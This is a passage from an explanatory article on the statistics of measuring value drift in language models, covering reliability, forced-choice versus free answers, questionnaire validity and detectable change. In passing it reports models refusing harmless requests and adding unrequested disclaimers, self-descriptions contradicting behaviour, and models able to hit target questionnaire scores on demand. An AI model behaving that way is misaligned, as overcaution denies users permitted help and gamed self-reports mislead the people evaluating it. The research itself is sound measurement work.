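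ratio = (spread between repeats + spread between prompts) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 valid combinations, or 42%. If the two kinds of noise are independent, a ratio of 1 means that a single answer has a reliability between 0.50 and 0.67. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o mini, so a newer or larger model isn't necessarily steadier.

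A question can have a low ratio even when some models answer it inconsistently. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median ratio was only 0.57, partly because four models always gave the highest rating. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 25 of the 29 alternative prompts. A researcher tracking Claude would need Claude's own figure, since the median doesn't show this inconsistency.

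Messing's results also show that a large sample can mislead. He compared single-judge scores of chatbot answers with the average over three judges and five prompts. The usual 95% confidence intervals, which ignored the choice of judge and prompt, worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time. The larger sample narrowed the intervals around the average for the particular judge and prompt used, which could differ from the average over all of them.

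A small pilot can show where extra requests would help. For the safety test, Messing projected that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. A value questionnaire that collects a digit from 0 to 5 needs no judge, so the budget is better spent on more wordings or items. If a classifier sorts free-text replies into verdicts, researchers should also test a second classifier.

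### What five models can tell you

Variance components for models are hard to estimate when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The models were tested both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold. A scaffold is software that organizes a model's work, for example by splitting a question among several copies of the model.

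Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient for an overall safety score across benchmarks and scaffolds, using five models after excluding one that lacked results for a benchmark. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the overall score could be anywhere from almost useless to very reliable. Leaving out one benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and restoring some excluded data lowered it to 0.00.

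The interval is so wide because the coefficient rests on only five models, however many answers each one gave. Gringras calculated the interval by repeating the same procedure 10,000 times: draw five models at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the coefficient. A draw contains only 3.4 different models on average, and the coefficient changes a lot depending on whether an unusual model is among them.

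Hung's main analysis also has only five models. Comparing them on 15 outcomes gives more information about their differences, but the estimate is still rough. If errors are normally distributed, the published components give a 95% interval of about 0.03 to almost 0.6 for the coefficient of 0.348. Reaching 0.80 could therefore take anywhere from about 15 to several hundred instruments. The best estimate is 38, though even 15 is far more than most studies use.

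### From fixed options to open answers

Letting a model answer freely instead of choosing from a list is one of the largest changes a researcher can make to an instrument. In Gringras's data, scores on the same safety questions differed by up to about 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended answers were also scored by an AI judge rather than by reading off a letter, so the gap reflects the combined effect of both changes.

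Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how prompts affect answers to the Political Compass Test in ten models from 2023, all now obsolete. When the prompt listed the four options but didn't insist on a choice, most models rarely picked one. In 95 of 100 sampled replies that picked no option, the model said it couldn't express an opinion. Researchers had got around this with prompts that demanded a choice. Röttger and colleagues tried several such prompts, including one saying the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. The more forceful prompts produced more valid answers from one version of GPT-3.5 but fewer from the Llama 2 models.

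Researchers reworded the opening question in ten ways for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that complied most. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than how it "perceives" the statement, moved its score from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis, both of which run from −10 to 10. The model stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, so reporting only the quadrant would have missed the change.

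Finally, they asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance, and used GPT-4 to classify each text as agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral made the same switch on 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

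Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so a general tendency is a more likely explanation than 42 separate changes of opinion. The models may have been inclined to agree when choosing from a list, to disagree when writing an opinion piece, or both. This resembles the tendency to affirm that Huang later found in GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect could still look like a political shift, because agreeing is left-wing for some statements and right-wing for others.

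Open answers were also sensitive to wording. GPT-3.5 switched sides on 13 statements across the ten free-text prompts, compared with 23 across the multiple-choice wordings. Röttger and colleagues recommend making only local claims, such as claims about how a model writes opinion pieces under specified conditions. In generalizability theory, this amounts to treating the format as fixed.

### Preferences between lives, with and without indifference

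Mazeika and colleagues relied on forced choice. They gave models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which implied state of the world the model preferred. The model had to reply "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how much the model favours it. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average utilities *μ*ₓ and *μ*ᵧ and variances *σ*ₓ² and *σ*ᵧ², the model prefers *x* with probability

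*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point. Equal utilities give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined standard deviation gives 84%.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also rarely contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a later replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. These results show good internal consistency, but Hung's forced-choice instrument used the same prompt and had no relationship with the numerical ramp.

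The best-known result concerned the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving *N* people = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

"Utility Engineering" concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but such a ratio can come from a weaker preference than it suggests. The paper models the utility of *N* lives in a country as *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is exp(difference in *b* / *a*). Suppose *a* is 0.2 and the standard deviation of the difference in utility is 1. A model that chose the Japanese option 68% of the time when the numbers were equal would then have an exchange rate of 10 to 1. The same preference gives a larger ratio when *a* is smaller, which means the model's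 choices depend less on the number of people.

Khan and colleagues tested whether the result depended on forcing a choice. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option and on a five-point scale with one. They ran the comparisons in both orders, with three repeats and a temperature of 1. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, as in the original study. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time, and every country scored exactly 0.50.

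The ranking didn't replicate once indifference was an option. Khan and colleagues concluded that the forced format had largely created the preferences. Their test was narrower than the original, since it covered one model and averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked directly, so choosing "no preference" could be a trained response to a sensitive question. Forced choice can also show indifference, because a model with no preference should choose each option about 50% of the time when both orders are combined. GPT-4o's departures from 50% were consistent, which needs an explanation even if it is only a habit for breaking ties.

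The test could mislead someone looking for drift with or without a neutral option. With one, every score was 0.50, and all the answers could stay at "no preference" even if GPT-4o's leanings changed slightly. Without one, an update that changed only how the model breaks ties could rearrange the whole ranking. Unreadable replies cause the same problem as in MoralChoice, because the replication of the forced-choice method counts each one as half a vote for each option. A rise in refusals would therefore look like growing indifference.

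## Whether stable answers measure values

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what researchers want to measure. It requires some reliability, because random error weakens the link between a score and everything else. In classical test theory, the correlation between a questionnaire score and a measure of behaviour has an upper limit:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

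If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.49 and the behaviour measure is perfectly reliable, the correlation between them can't exceed 0.70. Better reliability raises this limit, but the actual correlation can still be zero. The model that always picked the first option had perfectly repeatable scores that had nothing to do with its views on sacrifice.

### Stable for the wrong reason

A model may give stable answers because it has learned stock ones. If training has taught it to praise tolerance whenever a question is obviously about tolerance, it will do so every time, however it handles ordinary requests. In an earlier version of *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues tested how obvious the items are by asking ten models to name the Schwartz value that each one measured. The models were right for 89% of the items in the 40-item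 Portrait Values Questionnaire, but for only 20% of a set of realistic replies to everyday questions.

Disguising the items can expose stock answers. When Song and colleagues rewrote items to hide their subject, the models answered less consistently across items for the same value. Some of the original consistency probably came from the models recognising the subject. The rewriting may also have made the items worse, so researchers should check that people still answer the disguised items consistently.

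The model may also have memorized the questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. When the researchers removed the key word from an item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time. The models had also learned what the items measured. When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.1 points, while random answers would miss by about two.

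Much of this doesn't require memorization. Qwen3 14B recalled little of the items' text but missed its target scores by only 0.15 points, since any model that understands an item can work out which answer would score high. When the models had to reproduce items from the item numbers alone, their versions were on average no closer to the originals than a general definition of the value or trait, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better.

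New items with the same meaning can expose memorization, because the model can't have seen them in training. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, rewrote three questionnaires this way and gave both versions to 17 models and 144 people. Most models gave the same answers to both versions about as often as people did, so memorized wording probably wasn't the main reason for their answers. The new items were still easy to recognize as questions about sexism, racism or morality, so this check wouldn't expose stock answers.

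A habit of agreeing, like the one Röttger and colleagues may have found in GPT-3.5, can also produce stable scores. Questionnaire designers guard against this with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the score. The sexism questionnaire that Jung and colleagues used includes the statements that a man isn't complete without a woman's love and that men are complete without women. A model that agrees with both probably does so out of habit.

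Six of that questionnaire's 22 items are reverse-keyed. If a model answers 4 to every item on the 0 to 5 scale, the 16 ordinary items score 4 and the six reversed ones score 1, which gives an average of 3.2. Reversing half the items would bring the average to 2.5, the middle of the scale. That average would look like a moderate opinion, so researchers should also compare the model's answers on the two kinds of item. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, and a model that always answers 4 gets 24 out of 30 on every foundation.

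A model may also give the top mark every time. Its score then repeats perfectly, but it can't rise, and it may not fall until the model's leaning has weakened a lot. Forced-choice scores can saturate in the same way when a model is very decisive. To correct for generous marking, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, subtracted each model's average rating from its scores, much as Rozen and colleagues did, but this makes every score zero if every answer is the top mark. Counting the answers at the end of the scale shows how often this limit is reached. Items that set two values against each other can help, as long as the model doesn't always choose the same side.

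### Fewer flips without better judgment

Training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma 4 4B, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, hoping that better arguments would lead to better judgments. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged them in pairs. The training made the model more likely to write the kinds of argument that won.

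They tested the model on the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, on posts asking for advice, and on fables with a known moral. They also tried giving the original model four worked examples in the prompt instead of training it.

| | Original model | After training | Original model with four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Siding with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
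| Accepting the framing of the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The second row covers quarrels told from both sides. A model that sides with whoever tells the story contradicts itself, and can do so very reliably. Training halved the flips but barely changed this behaviour. The worked examples reduced both but also made the model far more likely to accept a user's framing.

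The drop in flips may not mean that the order of the options had less influence. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the original flips were probably sampling noise, which decreases as a model becomes more decisive. Repeating the scenarios in the same order would separate this noise from the effect of order. The consistency also didn't carry over to another task. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

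The experiment used only one small model. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained two variants, one on synthetic dilemmas and one with a different treatment of the model's reasoning. Both had similarly low flip rates, and both sided with the narrator more often than the main version did. Each variant had only one training run, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, a company that tracked only flips under reordering would have recorded an improvement while the model became more likely to accept a user's premises.

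### Do models with higher scores behave differently?

One way to test validity is to check whether models rank in the same order by questionnaire score and by behaviour. Jung and colleagues compared sexism scores with the wording of reference letters for men and women, racism scores with housing recommendations for Black and white users, and moral foundations scores with advice on dilemmas. The correlations were negative or weak for all three questionnaires. Models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more of that bias in their letters or recommendations.

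The behaviour measures also have problems. The letters described candidates named Kelly or Joseph, and the sexism measure counted words such as "warm" and "caring" as stereotypically female. Its word list also included "him" and "her", but not "his". Because "her" covers both "I recommend her" and "her work", ordinary grammar makes the letters about Kelly look more stereotyped. The models' letter scores may therefore partly reflect how often they used pronouns.

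In the housing task, the researchers measured how much better-off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users were. The gap grew with model size, from 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 3.21 for the 72B version. A model can only steer people to different neighbourhoods if it knows something about those neighbourhoods, and small models may know too little. Larger models also tended to have lower racism scores, so differences in knowledge could help produce a negative correlation between those scores and the gap.

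The questionnaires related to each other as theory predicts. For example, sexism and racism scores had a correlation of 0.47. But with only 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and none of the three the researchers tested did.

These questionnaires were designed for people, so their questions might be about the wrong things for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and reverse-keying about half of the direct statements. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Of the 300 items, 100 formed five scales. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every scale, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher.

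Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Error in the ratings can't explain such a low figure, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

The largest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity. But the verbosity scale hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), and seems to have tracked unrequested extras such as disclaimers and offers of further help. The correlation was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average.

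Using AI judges alone could have hidden part of this gap. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. Anyone who validates a questionnaire against behaviour should therefore have people rate at least some of the replies.

### Does a model apply its own priorities?

A second test of validity is whether the values a model ranks highest in a questionnaire also come first in the same model's other answers. Song and colleagues ran this test on eight downloadable models. The 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation fell to 0.31 when they compared the 40-item version with the probabilities the models assigned to realistic replies.

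Those replies came from Value Portrait, which has five replies to each of 104 real questions. An average of 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, and the participants also filled in the 21-item questionnaire. A reply counts as a security reply, for example, if people who scored higher on security tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts (a correlation of at least 0.3).

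This avoids relying on anyone's guess about which value a reply expresses, but many of the links may be accidental. With 520 replies and ten values, there are 5,200 possible correlations. Even if no reply were related to any value, about 110 correlations would pass the threshold by chance when 46 people rate each reply. The study used 286 links. They can't all be accidental, because Song and colleagues found that questionnaire answers also predicted which replies people identified with when those people's data weren't used to choose the links. But accidental links would lower the agreement between the two rankings.

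The scoring may lower it further. A value's score is the average log-probability of its replies, and different values have replies to different questions. Some replies are harder to predict because of their subject or length. In all eight models, power ranked higher by this method than on the questionnaire and hedonism ranked lower, possibly because of the texts. Correcting for length didn't close the gap, but that correction wouldn't remove differences between the questions. These effects would mostly cancel out if a researcher compared two versions of the same model, so the method may be better at detecting drift than at ranking a model's values.

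*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by using the same 5,144 situations in several formats. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers. The study covered 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. Many were base models, which often don't follow answer formats, and only 17 of the 35 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices.

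In a typical configuration among the 17, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 configurations passed all the researchers' checks, including consistent results across four sets of situations. Free answers matched the ratings less well. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Study | What the correlation compares | What it ranks | Correlation |
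|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Two versions of one questionnaire | Values within a model | 0.74 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Ratings and choices | Values within a model | 0.73 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Ratings and free answers | Values within a model | 0.43 |
| Song and colleagues | Questionnaire and probabilities of realistic replies | Values within a model | 0.31 |
| Contreras | Self-description and human ratings of replies | Models on a trait | 0.09 |

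Agreement falls as the second task becomes less like a questionnaire. The figure for free answers is the least certain because the software that looked for values in them often found none. No configuration had enough usable free answers for Chetvergov and colleagues to consider the match established.

Under one proposed rule, researchers combine ratings, choices and free answers into one value score only after two checks. First, each format must give reliable results and enough usable answers. Then the results must carry over between formats for the same situations. Otherwise the average can hide changes in the separate formats. If a model's ratings of security rose by half a point after an update and its choice score for security fell by the same amount, the combined score wouldn't change.

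### Whether the choices form a ranking

If a model weighs moral values against each other, its choices should be transitive. For example, if it considers cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should also consider cruelty worse than disrespect. Repeating each question can't test this, because a model could give the same three contradictory answers every time.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, with reasoning off. The test covered seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, the models judged which violation was worse. Each model did this for six sets of stories of differing severity, with the two options in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models.

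In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking. If a coin toss had decided every pair, that would happen in about one set in 416, so the choices had some structure. The model followed a ranking decisively, with a probability of at least 90% for every pair, in only eight sets, and six of those were from GPT-5.2.

The rankings depended heavily on the order of the options. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing that order changed the ranking or changed which choices contradicted it. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven, but second from last when the options were reversed. A preference for the first option can also create a ranking by itself. If the pairs always list the principles in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank the principles in that sequence.

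When Wasson and colleagues averaged all twelve sets for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For three of the four, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the model's individual sets, and the researchers call these averages an artifact.

That conclusion is partly too strong. If a model's tendency to choose the first or last option hides a real ranking, the ranking will appear only after averaging over both orders. Averaging over severity is harder to defend, because a model could reasonably rank serious and minor violations differently. A better test would average the two orders within each severity level and then compare the six rankings.

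Transitivity doesn't establish validity either. A model that ranked the principles alphabetically would pass perfectly.

### A score as a warning signal

Someone looking for drift can reply that none of this matters much. A score doesn't have to measure values in the human sense to be a useful sign that something has changed, as long as it moves when the behaviour of interest moves. This defence survives more of the evidence than it might seem to, because most of these studies compare different models or different values, not successive versions of one model. Here are two invented models:

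| | Loyalty score in March | Loyalty score in June | Replies advising loyalty in March | Replies advising loyalty in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 4.0 | 4.5 | 40% | 50% |

In either month, the model with the higher score advises loyalty less often, as in the negative correlations that Jung and colleagues found. Within each model, however, the score and the behaviour rise together, so a change in the score would be a good warning that the behaviour had changed. Conversely, a questionnaire could rank models perfectly but fail to detect when an update changes one of them.

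The defence therefore needs evidence from successive versions of the same model. Some of the updates should change the behaviour of interest by a known amount, and others should leave it unchanged. Researchers would have to measure the behaviour separately, using requests that don't resemble the questionnaire and raters who don't know the model's questionnaire scores. They should also test the questionnaire on updates that weren't used to choose its items.

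Missed changes and false alarms both matter. Suppose one update in ten changes behaviour, and a score flags 80% of those updates and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 updates, it would flag eight correctly and nine falsely.

Existing studies contain examples of both false alarms and missed changes. When Song and colleagues gave models demographic personas, the questionnaire scores shifted much as they differ between real groups of people, but the probabilities of realistic replies did not, so a monitor based on the questionnaire would have raised a false alarm. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the personas' behaviour changed over a long conversation while their questionnaire scores hardly moved, so such a monitor would have missed the change. It would also miss a change in a reasoning model if the model's answers hid it. These examples involve prompts and conversations, though,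 and an update to a model's weights might affect scores and behaviour differently.

A shift in a score can also correctly indicate that a model has changed but give the wrong idea of how. In the Gemma experiment, the flip rate fell by half, which would have correctly signalled a change, but not that the model had become more willing to accept a user's framing. Such a signal may be good enough for a company that responds to every alarm by testing the model's behaviour directly. A company that skips those tests when the score is unchanged needs much stronger evidence, because it would never discover the changes the score missed.

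## How large a change a questionnaire can detect

The results so far suggest a simple argument that value questionnaires can't detect drift. A model's score depends heavily on the form of the question, so the questionnaire is unreliable. The difference between two unreliable scores is mostly error, so nobody can tell whether a change in score between March and June is real.

Strong evidence shows that scores depend on a questionnaire's form. But the argument holds only if the form also causes error in the measured change, and often it doesn't. If a wording adds ten points to a model's score in both March and June, subtracting one score from the other removes the ten points.

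### What cancels when the form stays the same

Suppose each score is the sum of the model's leaning *V*, the effect of the form *F* and sampling noise *E*. The difference between two readings is then

June score − March score = (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + (*F*₂ − *F*₁) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁)

If the form has the same effect both times, the middle term is zero, however large the effect is. The noise doesn't cancel, because each reading has its own random error. The variances of the two errors add, so the standard error of a change is √2 times that of a single reading.

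Form effects sometimes change between readings, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's order effect did between June and August. That change would shift the support measured in a single option order by about 4 percentage points, even if the model's stance hadn't changed. Hardware can also shift scores. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Repeating the questions on the same server wouldn't reveal this difference.

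Kaplan makes the same argument about the AI judges that score free-text replies. A judge's biases cancel if it scores both versions in the same way, so it doesn't have to be more capable than the model it scores. However, it will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. A judge's errors can also make a change look smaller than it is. If a judge mislabels 10% of replies in each direction, the measured rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × the true rate, so a true change of five points appears as four.

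Using the same form twice therefore protects against false alarms better than against missed changes. If the model's stance hasn't changed, the two scores differ only by noise, but a real change can still fail to show up in the form used. This happened with the decisive model, whose support collapsed in the "approve" form but hardly moved in the "oppose" form.

### The minimum detectable change

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, which means they report a change only if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, noise would push about half of the measured differences below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

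minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the change = 2.8 × standard error

Kaplan multiplies the result by 1.16 for a 90% chance of detection and by 1.29 for a 95% chance. Halving the minimum detectable change requires four times as many answers, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers.

In an invented example, a reference set has 40 dilemmas, and a model accepts the sacrifice in each with a probability of 0.8. A single answer, scored 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Five repeats give 200 answers at each date, so the variance of the change is 2 × 0.16 / 200 = 0.0016 and its standard error is 4 percentage points. The set can then detect a change as small as 11 points, or 3.5 points with fifty repeats.

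A smaller change can still cross the detection threshold by chance, but the measurement will then exaggerate it. With five repeats, a true change of 5 points has a 24% chance of producing an estimate beyond the 7.8-point threshold. Any such estimate in the right direction will be at least 50% larger than the true change.

### When the form effect changes too

The 3.5 points apply to the form that the researcher used. A claim about the model's leaning in general also has to allow for forms that react differently to an update. Let *C* be the variance of the measured change between forms, apart from sampling noise, and *N* the variance of a single answer. With *k* items, *w* forms and *r* repeats of each form at each date,

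variance of the change = *C* / *w* + 2*N* / (*k* × *w* × *r*)

Repeating a form reduces only the second term. The next table assumes that the measured change has a standard deviation of 5 points between forms, also an invented figure.

| Design at each date | Answers per reading | Detectable change if all forms react alike | Detectable change if forms differ by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One form, 5 repeats | 200 | 11 points | 18 points |
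| One form, 50 repeats | 2,000 | 3.5 points | 14 points |
| Ten forms, 5 repeats each | 2,000 | 3.5 points | 5.7 points |
| Fifty forms, asked once each | 2,000 | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |

With one form, the smallest detectable change can't be below 14 points, even if the researcher reads the model's token probabilities perfectly. The researcher also wouldn't know about the problem, because a single form gives no information about how forms differ. If the average change over all possible forms after an update were zero, a researcher who used fifty repeats of one form and allowed only for sampling noise would still report a change 63% of the time.

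The minimum of 5.7 points is slightly too low, because it applies only if the researcher already knows how much forms differ. Estimating this from the ten forms adds uncertainty and raises the minimum to about 6.4 points.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found false alarm rates like this in a survey of simulated shoppers. Ten models played personas who said whether they would want a product that a customer had described. In a null test, both sets of descriptions were about sneakers, but in different words. A standard test that counts how many personas lean each way should have found a difference 5% of the time. With fifty personas, it did so 31% to 72% of the time for nine of the models. (The tenth always answered yes.)

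The test failed because it treated the personas as independent. A paraphrase that makes one persona keener tends to make the others keener too, so adding personas doesn't average out the paraphrase's effect. Helm and Priebe instead averaged over the personas for each paraphrase and tested whether the paraphrases agreed on the direction of the difference. With fifty personas, this gave false alarms in 2% to 8% of tests.

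The sneaker experiment resembles a drift study that uses different paraphrases in March and June. If a study uses the same paraphrases both times and their effects don't change, the effects cancel and the ordinary test works. Helm and Priebe's statistical model gives both products the same paraphrase effects, which implies that the ordinary test should have worked, so the experiment supports their warning better than the statistical model does.

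They also compared two ways of dividing 100 answers per persona on each product between paraphrases and repeats, this time to detect a difference between sneakers and boots. For the largest Qwen model, tests detected a difference 29% of the time with five paraphrases and twenty repeats, and 90% of the time with twenty paraphrases and five repeats. Some of this gain comes from the test itself, which randomly flips the sign of each paraphrase's difference to see what chance would produce. Five paraphrases allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest exact *p*-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. An exact test of this kind needs at least six paraphrases to pass a 5% threshold.

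### Why a change score can have low reliability

The original argument also relies on a well-known result in measurement theory. If two readings have the same spread and the same reliability *r*, and they correlate at *c*, then

reliability of the change = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The difference between two very reliable scores can be unreliable. If two readings each have a reliability of 0.90 and their correlation is 0.85, the reliability of their difference is (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or 0.33.

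The 0.33 can be worked out for a group of models whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points at both dates. The variance of each reading is 0.25, of which 10%, or 0.025, is error. The changes have a variance of 2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.075. The errors of the two readings account for 0.05 of this, and true differences in how much the models changed account for the remaining 0.025, a third of the total.

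The coefficient is low because the models changed by similar amounts, which makes them hard to rank by size of change. This matters when comparing which of twenty products drifted most, or when testing whether drift correlates with the amount of further training. Detecting a change in a single model depends instead on the standard error. Here it is √0.05, or 0.22 points, so a change of 0.63 points is detectable.

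In the extreme case, an update raises every model's true score by exactly one point. The reliability of the change is then zero, because the true changes don't differ between models. But each change is about 4.5 standard errors, so it would be easy to detect.

### Choosing items that can move

Dropping the items on which a model is nearly undecided makes a reference set steadier but less sensitive. The logistic model that Huang used shows this loss of sensitivity. In it, a small shift in stance changes the probability *p* of endorsing an action in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a single answer. The number of answers needed to detect the shift is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the change in probability, and therefore to 1 / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

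The table follows one small shift in stance, just large enough to move an evenly divided item from 50% to 55%.

| Endorsement before the shift | Standard deviation of one answer | Effect of the shift | Answers needed, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | +5.0 points | 1 |
| 80% | 40 points | +3.0 points | 1.6 |
| 95% | 22 points | +0.9 points | 5.3 |
| 99% | 10 points | +0.2 points | 25 |

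Answers to the 99% item are very stable, but detecting this shift with that item would take about 25 times as many answers as with the evenly divided item. Tracking rare behaviour takes many replies for the same reason. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model.

The evenly divided items are also the most sensitive to framing. In the logistic model, the effect of wording enters the formula in the same way as a shift in stance, so an item sensitive to one is equally sensitive to the other, and choosing different items can't remove the problem. The researcher has to deal with framing by using several forms and keeping the same set. Items between about 20% and 80% are a reasonable compromise, since they need at most 1.6 times as many answers as an evenly divided item.

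A good set also has some items that the model endorses more than half the time and some that it endorses less than half the time. Suppose a model becomes more decisive without changing its stance. An item it endorsed 73% of the time might rise to 88%, and one it endorsed 27% of the time might fall to 12%. A set with only items like the first would show a 15-point rise in support for sacrifice. In a balanced set, the two changes cancel in the average, while a real shift in stance would move both items in the same direction.

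Researchers who use pilot results to choose items should collect a new baseline afterwards. Suppose most items in a pool have true rates near 80%, and a researcher asks each five times and keeps those that score 40% or 60%. Many of these will have scored low by chance. Their measured scores will rise at the next reading, and the rise will look like drift if the researcher uses the pilot answers as the baseline.

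### False alarms

If the researcher tests each of the 40 dilemmas separately at the 5% level, an unchanged model will produce two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The same calculation, which assumes independent errors, gives 62% for 19 separate Schwartz values and 23% for five moral foundations.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method, which is slightly more powerful, compares the smallest of 40 *p*-values with 5%/40, the next with 5%/39 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, which suits a first screening of many items. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing language models. The library applies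 these corrections to every comparison the user runs, not just those the user reports.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real changes harder to detect. If a model chooses one option in a dilemma 80% of the time, the smallest change that fifty repeats at each date can detect is roughly 22 percentage points. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 40 to correct for 40 tests raises this to more than 30 points. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, had a similar problem when it compared 37 models in all 666 possible pairs. With 100 paired observations per comparison, the correction raised the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

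Testing only the total score avoids the correction but can miss changes that cancel out or affect few items. Kaplan found that an overall score stayed within the noise while one of its seven parts clearly fell. A researcher can instead choose a few scores in advance, such as the total and the five foundations, and correct for six tests. Another option is to test once whether anything changed, by dividing each item's change by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up. For an unchanged model and 40 items, the sum averages about 40 and exceeds 56 only about 5% of the time. This test can detect changes in opposite directions, but it doesn't identify which items changed.

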